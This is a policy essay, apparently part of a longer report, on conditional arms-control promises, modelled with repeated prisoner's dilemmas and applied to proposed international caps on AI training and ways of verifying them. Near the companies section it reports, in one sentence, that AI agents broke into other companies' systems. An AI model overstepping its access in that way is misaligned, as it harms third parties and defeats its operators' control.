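A conditional promise can hold in a prisoner's dilemma if the two states face it repeatedly. Each state could, for example, hold back until it detects a breach and then race permanently. The French gas reservation comes close to this strategy if a breach releases France from the ban for the rest of a war.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, ten points next period are worth nine now. A state that keeps its promise gets R in every period, for a total value of R/(1−δ). A cheater gets T for the L periods before the other side detects the breach, and P from then on. The total value of cheating is [T(1−δ^L) + Pδ^L]/(1−δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

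δ^L ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

If each state would abandon restraint permanently after detecting cheating, mutual restraint holds when δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Here k is the number of periods before cheating is detected, δ is the discount factor, and T, R and P are a state's payoffs per period from undetected cheating, mutual restraint and the collapse of restraint. The right side divides the cheater's gain per period before detection by the drop in its payoff afterwards. The left side shrinks as detection takes longer. With R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9 and T = 4, the right side is one third, so restraint holds if detection takes up to ten periods (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, 0.9^11 ≈ 0.31). If T is 10, the right side is seven ninths and restraint can survive a delay of only two periods.

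| Payoff for cheating alone (T) | Longest delay if δ is 0.9 | Longest delay if δ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 periods | 1 period |
| 5 | 6 periods | 1 period |
| 10 | 2 periods | None |

Inspections that are good enough for one weapon may be useless for a more tempting one, even if they detect cheating equally well for both.

δ reflects how patient a government is and whether it expects the arrangement, or itself, to last. A government that thinks it is losing a war has little reason to value its enemy's restraint next year. At δ=0.5, the promise holds against even the mild temptation of 4 only if cheating is detected within one period. Iraq turned to gas while it was losing ground to Iran, which fits this pattern.

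The formula also holds only if the victim can push the cheater's payoff down to P. Faster detection doesn't help a state that can't retaliate. Ethiopia detected Italy's gas attacks quickly but had no way to retaliate, so Italy kept most of what it gained.

### False alarms

Now suppose that each state also wrongly sees a breach in 2 per cent of periods, independently of the other, and that either mistake ends the promise for good. The promise then has about a 67 per cent chance (0.98^20) of surviving ten periods and a 13 per cent chance of surviving fifty. The first false alarm comes after about twenty-five periods on average, so two states that never cheated would probably still end up in an arms race.

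False alarms also make cheating more attractive, because a state has less reason to protect a promise that may collapse anyway. If mistakes are equally common whether or not anyone is cheating, they multiply δ by 0.98², the chance that both states get through a period without one. That lowers δ from 0.9 to about 0.86. The longest delay at which the promise still holds then falls from ten periods to seven when T is 4, and from two to one when T is 10.

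A government can shorten the delay by acting on weaker evidence, as the French reservation allowed, but it will then make more mistakes.

A milder response than racing forever reduces the damage. Suppose T is 4 and detection takes five periods. Without false alarms, five periods of racing followed by a return to restraint are enough to make cheating unprofitable. With the 2 per cent error rate it takes six, and two honest states would then hold back in about four periods out of five indefinitely. Slower detection requires a longer punishment, so rivals can return to restraint soon after a breach only if they detect it quickly. Without false alarms, a delay of eight periods requires eleven periods of racing, and a delay of ten requires twenty-six.

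### Tit for tat and its weakness

The best-known evidence on forgiveness comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which submitted programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. Tit for tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod credited its success to never cheating first, retaliating promptly and returning to cooperation as soon as the opponent did. It was also easy to understand and wasn't designed to outscore its opponent.

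In the second tournament, Axelrod didn't tell the entrants how long the matches would be, so no program could plan to cheat on the last move. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the code of the tournament's 63 programs and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31 per cent, so the original tournament might have had a different winner with different random numbers.

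The competition also suited tit for tat. Many entrants knew it had won the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate with it, and the programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, tit for tat did not finish in the top sixteen. Most of the leaders were programs that computers had trained for the game, and they did well partly by exploiting weak opponents.

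Mistakes cause tit for tat more trouble. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one cheats by accident, the other retaliates on the next move, the first then retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating between cheating and cooperating. Each averages 2.5 points a move instead of 3. A further mistake may restore cooperation or leave both cheating on every move. Over a long match with even a tiny error rate, their average falls to 2.25.

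In the rebuilt tournament, flipping 1 per cent of moves at random cut cooperation from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit for tat lost first place. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. It mostly plays the same way but has routines for breaking out of mutual cheating and alternating retaliation. The comparison is a little unfair because the entrants might have made their programs more forgiving if the rules had included mistakes.

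A simple remedy is to overlook some breaches at random. If both players overlook one in three, an accidental breach leads to only two more on average, instead of an endless exchange. With Axelrod's payoffs, they can't safely overlook more than that. A player that cheats once and then cooperates gets 5 points, followed by a one-in-three chance of 3 and otherwise nothing. Its average total over the two moves is 6, the same as for steady cooperation, so any greater leniency would let occasional cheating earn more than cooperating. The generous version can do well even without mistakes. It finished third, just ahead of tit for tat, when the researchers added the entries from a later tournament to Axelrod's.

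Like tit for tat, some treaty conditions limit the response, such as Britain's 1998 statement on attacks against civilians and the 1930 naval treaty's rule on matching increases. But a program playing tit for tat always receives its opponent's actual move, while two governments can each sincerely believe that the other broke the agreement first. They may also disagree about what is proportionate. If each thinks its own response only matches the last one and the other sees it as slightly larger, the responses escalate even though both governments intend to follow tit for tat.

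Joanne Gowa raised a broader objection in a review of Axelrod's book for *International Organization* (1986). Gowa considered the book very important but thought that states are less isolated and less selfish than the players in the game, and that the theory understates the effect of domestic politics. A president may want to overlook a minor breach, for example, while the legislature demands retaliation.

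### Promises among many states

With more than two states, a condition about who joins can be as effective as the threat of retaliation in getting states to hold back. Suppose there are ten states, and each one that holds back loses 4 points but gives every state, including itself, 1 point. If all ten hold back, each gets 6. A state that cheats while the other nine hold back gets 9, and a state that holds back alone gets −3, so no state wants to go first.

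If the treaty takes effect only when all ten states have joined, a state can safely sign early because it gives up nothing until the rest have joined. This condition also removes the reward for staying out, since a state can no longer get 9 while the others carry out the treaty. It has to choose between 6 with the treaty and 0 without it.

The condition also gives great power to a holdout, a state that matters to a treaty but stays outside it. If nine states have joined, the tenth can deny them a combined gain of 54 points. It can demand concessions worth up to that amount, even though it would benefit from joining without them. Every signatory has an incentive to be the last to join, and if two hold out at once there may be no treaty. France had this power over the 1922 gas ban.

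Negotiators can weaken holdouts by letting the treaty start with any seven states and lapse if membership falls below seven. No particular state is then essential, so none can demand much. Each member gets 3 points, but the three outsiders get 7 each without holding back at all, so every state would rather be an outsider. This may not matter much for a treaty among similar countries, but it matters a great deal if one of the outsiders is the rival that the members worry about most. A model of ten equal states then fits poorly, and the treaty may be worth little without that rival.

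The threat to stop complying if a rival does is weak against a state that gains little from mutual compliance. The economic model in *The Hidden Bias of the Vienna Convention* (2011) shows that reciprocal reservations give a strategic advantage to states that find a treaty burdensome and benefit little from it. If one state would gain a lot from a mutual ban and another almost nothing, the second can opt out by reservation. It must then release the first from the same duty, but it loses very little by doing so, while the first loses protection it valued.

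Conditions about conduct can also make one departure lead to others. Suppose state A leaves a ban for reasons of its own. B will leave once one state has gone, C once two have, and so on up to J, which will leave once nine have. A's departure releases B, the two together release C, and eventually all ten are out. If C instead waited for three departures, the process would stop after B and eight states would remain. An observer who saw only that most members were content could easily miss the difference between these cases.

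The other parties to the naval treaty responded to Britain's extra destroyers within weeks, while most members of the landmine treaty have so far stayed in after five of Russia's neighbours left. Members of the landmine treaty are probably more tolerant because few of them expect to fight a country that has left.

False alarms also add up. If ten states each make a mistake in 2 per cent of periods, and any one mistake releases everybody, the chance that the treaty lasts ten periods is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. A condition that applies pair by pair, like the French one without its words about allies, is much less fragile, because a mistake by one state about another ends only one of the forty-five relationships.

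The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two kinds of reciprocity in the same issue of International Organization as Gowa's review. In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In diffuse reciprocity, states measure equivalence less strictly, may treat their partners as a group, and rely more on norms of obligation. Keohane thought neither was a perfect formula for cooperation and that some institutions, particularly in trade, combined benefits of both.

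The gas reservations rely mostly on specific reciprocity, since each state's duty to another depends on what that state or its allies do. This gives a rival a clear reason to comply, but it requires the two states to agree on what happened and what would be an equal response. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to diffuse reciprocity, since the victim of a gas attack looks to the other members for help instead of replying in kind. That avoids an exchange of gas attacks but leaves the victim dependent on countries that may do very little, as Ethiopia was on the League.

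### When one breach gives a lasting advantage

The repeated-game model fails most seriously when cheating changes the terms of later rounds. In Axelrod's tournaments, a cheater gained a few points and then faced the same opponent on the same terms. But a state that cheats on a weapons treaty may still be ahead when its rival finds out and both begin an arms race.

Suppose the cheater's lead raises its payoff after detection from P to W. The condition for restraint becomes δ^L ≥ (T−R)/(T−W). With T=4, R=3 and δ=0.9, restraint survives a delay of up to ten periods if W is 1, six if W is 2, and three if W is 2.5. If W reaches 3, the payoff from joint restraint, being caught no longer leaves the cheater worse off, so no amount of patience can sustain restraint. The threat can then work only if the rival discovers the breach before the cheater gains its lead.

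Inspection therefore has to limit the size of a lead as well as expose cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses controls built into computer chips, makes this case for agreements on AI. An agreement that relies on verification would probably be more stable overall if it made a large lead harder to build, even though it may look unstable because a state could suddenly leave it.

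Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows that the time available to respond can shrink even when everybody complies. In the model, two countries pause the development of their most capable AI, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need twelve months to catch up, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme started after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one started after two years in 5.7, although the visible gap hadn't changed.

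Gan sets the value of cheating undetected at 3.2, joint restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and waiting while the rival advances at 0.6. With these payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of discovery in time is enough to deter cheating. When the countries have less time to respond, they must pay for more monitoring to keep the chance that high. They stop being willing to pay when monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement, which happens after 18.9 months in the main example. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin.

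These dates depend on assumed values, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the two most important ones, the worth of survival and of strategic control. A 32 per cent chance of detection also offers little protection to a government that has misjudged its rival, because a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. However, the follower's lead in the model is temporary. Even if the leader waits out a three-year pause without responding, it still reaches the final level of capability first, so cheating benefits the follower only if it can use its lead while it lasts.

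An agreement between two equally advanced countries is harder to sustain. If merely getting ahead is decisive, a secret advance succeeds at once and monitoring can't deter it. If a country needs a lead equal to twelve months of full-speed progress, the agreement can last 12.4 months on the same assumptions about cost. If six months' progress is enough, the agreement can't begin. The size of the lead a country needs may therefore matter more than how quickly inspectors work.

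A threat to resume racing must also be believable. Gan's main example assumes that a country would rather race than wait while its rival pulls ahead. But in the scenario behind the model, an immediate race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would do better to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, and a follower that knew this would not fear detection. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4.

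Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of a race favours cooperation. If each country would do worse by cheating while the other complies than by joint restraint, neither needs a threat to keep it honest. But if one government thinks it could cheat safely, the danger that makes its rival want an agreement also makes that rival reluctant to retaliate.

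## Making AI limits depend on the United States and China joining

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding international limit on training AI. The two governments have agreed to talk about the risks, but President Trump has said the United States will not slow down. Governments that want a limit must therefore decide whether to start without the two leading powers or wait until both join.

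### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. After the Washington summit the two governments announced a channel for handling incidents that involve AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.)

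On the day Xi flew home, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying he would rather not cooperate with China on AI because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that a week later he again rejected such cooperation and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

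In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement.

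None of these steps restricts what either country may build. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". Their positions do differ, but Xi has not offered a cap either, and a country that is behind has more to gain from a slowdown than the one that is ahead.

China is much further behind the United States in chips than in AI models. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier product from the American company Nvidia, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. He has an interest in describing the US restrictions as effective. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened them again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. On AI models, Scher, Abecassis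 and colleagues estimated in late 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

Each government has its own reason to want the other in any agreement. The United States could lose its short lead if it stopped alone, and China could fall much further behind if it did.

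### Why the 1925 condition does not carry over

The French membership condition could work because an army chooses whom to attack with gas, whereas training an AI model is not directed at any particular state. If China accepted a cap on training but exceeded it because the United States had stayed out, it would also have the larger model in its dealings with Brazil and Japan, even if both had kept to the cap.

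A ban on possessing weapons raises the same difficulty, but AI makes it worse. The owner of a trained model can easily copy its files, while a factory has to make every gas shell. A model that its developers can't control also may not be aimed at anyone. It could harm the country that built it and every member of the treaty, so releasing China from the cap only "toward the United States" would have no practical meaning.

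If a cap on AI training depends on the United States and China joining, it therefore has to start or stop applying to all parties at the same time, similar to the Biological Weapons Convention's rule on entry into force.

Some other AI rules could follow the 1925 pattern. Each attack by AI agents on hospital computers has a target, so a state could limit its promise not to launch such attacks to other members of the treaty. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described is also a rule about use. Duties to share information can also apply between pairs of states. For example, China could send a list of its data centres only to governments that had sent theirs.

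Under a "conditional AI safety treaty", limits take effect when AI systems reach dangerous capabilities, rather than when particular states join. Its drafters would still have to decide what happens if systems reach those capabilities while the United States or China is not a party.

### Forty states and a cap on training

Suppose forty states negotiate a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model on a member's territory. Thirty-nine states ratify it, including China, but the United States does not. The treaty's terms determine what happens next.

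Suppose an unconditional draft takes effect once any twenty states have ratified it, and China and thirty-eight other states join but the United States does not. Chinese developers must stop at the cap, while American developers can continue at home. The treaty prevents American companies from training larger models in the thirty-nine member states, which matters if they rent many data centres there. But most members other than China have no developer near the cap, so China makes almost the whole sacrifice. China would probably not ratify such a treaty, and the more likely result is one that neither power joins, like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

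A draft that waits for both the United States and China binds no state until both have joined. The thirty-nine ratifications have no effect yet, and a Chinese company may still train a model of any size. China risks nothing by ratifying, so its ratification is weak evidence of how it would act under a cap. If the United States joins, every duty will begin on the same day, and the inspectors who have to check the cap will never have visited a data centre.

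Under a staged draft, reporting and inspection begin at once for the thirty-nine members, but the cap takes effect only when the United States and China have both joined. Until then, China declares its large data centres and lets inspectors check what the chips in them are doing, while its developers can still train models without a cap.

| Draft | What binds the 39 members now | What American ratification changes | Who can block the cap |
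|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Cap, reports and inspections | The United States accepts the same duties | Nobody |
| Waiting | Nothing | All duties begin | The United States or China |
| Staged | Reports and inspections | The cap begins, and inspectors enter the United States | The United States or China |

The early inspections save time later. Suppose inspectors need eighteen months to find a large country's chips and develop reliable methods, but only six once they have practised elsewhere. If the United States joins after two years, inspectors can check the cap from month 30 under the staged draft, but only from month 42 under the waiting draft. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a secret project would need only a third as much computing at month 42 as at month 30, which would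 make it easier to hide.

Mistakes made while practising inspections also do less harm before the cap begins. If inspectors wrongly report a hidden data centre in China during the first stage, the governments can argue about the finding and improve the methods. Once the cap is in force, the same mistake could lead a rival to abandon it.

China could object that it would be revealing its computing power while the United States revealed nothing. In 1938, Japan had a similar objection to disclosing its naval plans. Sending reports only to members would not fully solve the problem, because some members would be American allies and might pass them on. Negotiators could start with less sensitive facts, such as the locations of the largest sites. They could also let each state submit a sealed declaration that the others may open only after both powers have joined. This would prevent a state from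 quietly changing its figures to suit the negotiations, but not from lying in the original declaration.

Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would reassure anyone, since Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was hiding chips. That is a good reason not to base a cap on declarations alone, but a weaker reason not to collect them, because intelligence agencies can compare a declaration with what they already know, and it is useful to discover a large discrepancy early.

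The United States and China could begin this work without a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote before the September dialogue that nobody should expect it to produce a treaty, but urged the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

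### The case for making the cap wait

The main argument for the condition is that a one-sided cap may require a large sacrifice and achieve little. If the United States stopped alone for two years, and the estimate of its six-month lead is right, a Chinese company would catch up after six months and could lead for the next eighteen. The world would then face the same dangerous technology slightly later, under a different government. Morrow's data on the laws of war also support this argument, since compliance was worst in wars where only one side had ratified the relevant treaty.

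Six months may still be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make models safer. But this argument supports a short delay that a leader can make without losing its lead, and it becomes weaker once a rival has caught up.

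The condition also removes the reward for staying out, because the United States would get Chinese restraint only by accepting the cap itself.

Ratification should be easier too. The United States can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and some of them will ask what happens if China never joins. If the treaty includes the condition, supporters can answer that American companies lose nothing until Chinese companies face the same cap. The Biological Weapons Convention, which named countries that had to ratify it before it could take effect, did so less than three years after it opened for signature.

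The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial counterexample. The United States accepted its ban before Russia did, but by then Washington had concluded that it could do without chemical weapons. Few people in the American government would say the same of advanced AI. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### The case against

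That remark also illustrates the main objection, that the condition gives a veto to whichever power is less willing. In late 2026 that power is the United States, whose president calls the danger "a hoax". Under the waiting draft, his refusal would stop thirty-nine other governments from carrying out a treaty they had ratified.

Supporters of the condition can reply that those governments would achieve little with a cap that omitted the leading American companies. This is a fair reason to delay the cap. But the thirty-nine could use reports and inspections among themselves, so it doesn't justify a draft that delays those too.

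The veto problem gets worse if drafters name more countries, but they will have a reason to do so. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement confined to the United States and China would hold for only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. Suppose each named country has a 70 per cent chance of ratifying within five years, independently of the others. The treaty then has a 49 per cent chance of taking effect within five years if it names two countries, and about 17 per cent if it names five. The test ban treaty named forty-four and has still not taken effect. It would probably be better to bind countries beyond the first two when they join, and to use trade measures against those that don't.

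Delay does more harm to an AI cap than it did to older arms treaties. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a cap that starts three years late allows models that would have needed twenty-seven times as much computing when negotiators set it. Negotiators could write in a threshold that falls each year, or let a technical body lower it, but someone may still train a dangerous model before the cap begins. A late ban on poison gas could still require states to destroy their shells, whereas a cap on training does nothing about a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues note that governments would then have to control how people run the model, which requires more intrusive measures.

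A conditional cap can also give each power an excuse for inaction, since it can ratify and praise the treaty while blaming the other for the delay. But governments already make such excuses without a conditional cap. Trump cites competition with China as his reason for not slowing AI development, and in 2026 the United States responded to Russia's offer on New START by asking for an agreement that included China.

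The condition may even make the excuse harder to use, because an American president could no longer argue that a cap would bind only Americans if China had ratified. The president could still answer that China had given up nothing by ratifying. That would be true of the waiting draft but less true of the staged draft, under which China would already have let inspectors into its data centres.

The treaty could limit the delay by setting a deadline. If either power has not joined after, say, two years, the members would have to meet and decide whether to start the cap among themselves. The deadline should fall before companies commit to data centres that the cap would make useless, to avoid the problem Britain had with its battleship guns in 1936.

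### An agreement built around the two powers

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which could take decades.

The draft measures a training run by the total number of calculations it uses and prohibits runs above 10^24, a 1 followed by twenty-four zeros. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The cap is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum.

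Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to perform 10^24 calculations, so hiding a group below the limit would not help a cheater much without a way to connect many such groups. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because better algorithms would otherwise gradually make the cap meaningless.

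The United States and China are the only initial members of the executive council that runs the agreement. The council makes all its active decisions by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the computing thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

These rules make the agreement's operation depend on both powers being members, and each keeps its veto after joining. Neither can be outvoted by the other's allies, which should make the agreement easier for both governments to accept. But Article III lets the council approve challenge inspections, and because the council decides by consensus, either power could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters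 vote. The draft compensates by relying heavily on each power's own intelligence services. It is a move away from an earlier version, which had a highly centralised international authority.

### States outside the Scher agreement

Unlike the Geneva Protocol, the Scher agreement would put heavy pressure on outsiders to join. Article I would let only parties own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Parties would deny non-parties access to these chips and factories. Each party would also have to assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable measures to prevent non-party states from developing superintelligence.

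Article XII of the draft covers the stronger measures, which it calls "Protective Actions." Article XI sets out a procedure for settling disputes that is meant to keep unnecessary ones to a minimum. Scher and colleagues describe enforcement that starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those fail, countries could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, both in rogue projects inside the coalition and in states outside it.

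Scher and colleagues justify this by comparing their agreement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway, and North Korea joined and then left. The treaty has been useful despite these failures. But Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a mass exchange of nuclear weapons, so they cannot accept even one failure.

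All the coercive measures in the draft depend on that judgment. If it is right, a state that stays outside and keeps building threatens every other state, and the others can't simply accept its refusal to sign. If the danger is much smaller, or if nobody can tell how close a project is to superintelligence, attacking a data centre could start a war to prevent something that would not have happened. An attack would also be hard to justify legally, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, and the parties cannot make attacking an outsider lawful by agreeing to permit it. Export controls are much easier to justify, since governments generally may refuse to sell.

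The pressure would work best on countries that need foreign chips and have no nuclear weapons. It would not work in the forty-state example, because China and thirty-eight others could hardly cut the United States off from chips that American companies design. It is also less of a threat to China than it once was, because Washington already withholds the best chips. Beijing might be more attracted by a treaty that gave China supervised use of better chips in return for accepting the cap. But Bessent presents the American technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests that the administration does not see the controls as something to trade.

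Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The draft in the forty-state example uses similar stages for a similar reason, since governments can take the early steps before they are ready to accept a cap.

### What middle powers could do first

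Countries such as Canada, Japan and Germany could adopt a cap among themselves without waiting for the United States or China. In the example, their treaty would include thirty-eight states. Five Central American countries made a similar agreement on poison gas in 1923.

A middle-power cap would burden its members little and have little effect at first, because few of them have companies at the frontier. It could matter more if the United States and China did agree to stop, because Scher and colleagues estimate that developers in other countries would then become the main danger within a couple of years. A cap already in force among those countries would restrict many of those developers.

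Middle powers could contribute sooner by working on inspection. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes collaborate on technical capacity for verification and on guidelines for automated AI research. Washington and Beijing may each find it easier to admit inspectors from a third country than from the other. Either power would also find it harder to dismiss methods as untried if several governments had tested them on their own data centres.

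Some middle powers also have leverage. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, memory and manufacturing for advanced chips, and their governments could refuse exports to buyers that reject inspection. If these governments acted together, they could slow both powers. This would be risky, because most of them rely on the United States for their security and sell a great deal to both countries. Either power could also offer one supplier better terms to keep exporting. The Scher agreement would give such states another way to take part, because the two powers could expand the council to include countries with particular leverage over AI development.

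### Companies that would slow down together

AI companies have made conditional statements of their own. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they acknowledged that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. After Amodei called in September for companies to slow down together, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft indicated that they agreed.

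These statements are much weaker than a promise to pause if others do. The July statement did not call for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing. Amodei's proposal does not involve halting training. Neither the statement nor Amodei's three steps specified which rivals would have to slow down, by how much, or what would count as proof. The French gas reservation was also vague about evidence, but it named the act that would release France. A company that expects its rivals to refuse can support a joint slowdown without expecting to slow down itself.

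David Sacks, who used to lead the Trump administration's AI policy, replied that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also pointed out that caution is in companies' own interest, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. Sacks is right that a company can hold back a dangerous model on its own, and OpenAI paused its own training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems in July. But one company's restraint doesn't stop the others, and the signatories were worried about the pace of the whole industry.

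Amodei separates what a company can do alone from what requires others to cooperate. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever its competitors did. Limits on the rate of progress would come from coordination among companies in democratic countries and then from an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, though not strictly in that order. As in the staged draft, the checks can begin without waiting for a rival because they are much less of a burden than the limit and make a later promise easier to believe.

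American companies face legal obstacles to coordinating with each other and need government support to do it, according to Amodei. The government already has some power to impose a limit directly. In June 2026 it suspended two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks. It used export control law, Garekar explains, because the country had no law specifically on AI safety. If China accepted a cap, the government could probably restrict at least some American models quickly, but a lasting cap on training would need firmer legal authority than an export rule.

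## Releasing parties from AI limits when a rival breaks them

Suppose the United States ratifies the forty-state treaty, so that the cap on training binds both leading powers. A year later, American intelligence officers suspect that China is secretly training a model well above the cap. The drafters could have included a conduct condition that releases the United States from its limits in this situation, but they would have had to specify what counts as a breach, who confirms it and on what evidence, how far the release goes, and when the limits return. Good terms depend on how large a secret project can grow before anyone finds it.

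### How large a project can stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent. Sites of that size are recognisable by their cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site that draws a tenth as much power uses the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred chips fit in a twelve-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones.

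The owners in the test were not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Investigators have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, more than enough for a hidden stockpile of that size.

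Electricity records can help reveal a secret data centre, because data centres draw a steady load day and night. But the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, so a secret one would not stand out. A state could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. It also estimates that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with the same power supply could do about four times as much computing after three years.

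Some researchers have worried that states could hide data centres on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that a state could power and cool 100,000 chips underwater but would struggle to repair them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost could run such a cluster underwater. Teague and colleagues consider a site underground, or one disguised as ordinary industry, more likely.

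An underwater cluster is easiest to detect while its owner is building it. Satellites would rarely detect its heat once it was running, but the builders would need steel pressure vessels from a few known shipyards and one of perhaps twenty to thirty ships that can lay the power cable. Data centres on land can also be detected during construction. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images to date when a site is cleared and when its buildings are roofed and completed, and finds that data centres come into operation in stages over months or years. This gives other governments some warning, unless the owner moves chips into an existing building.

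A state could also spread a training run over many small clusters instead of using one large site. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that developers are getting better at this, which makes inspections less effective. They suggest asking the companies that supply other specialised data-centre parts for their records, and checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors check the design of nuclear plants.

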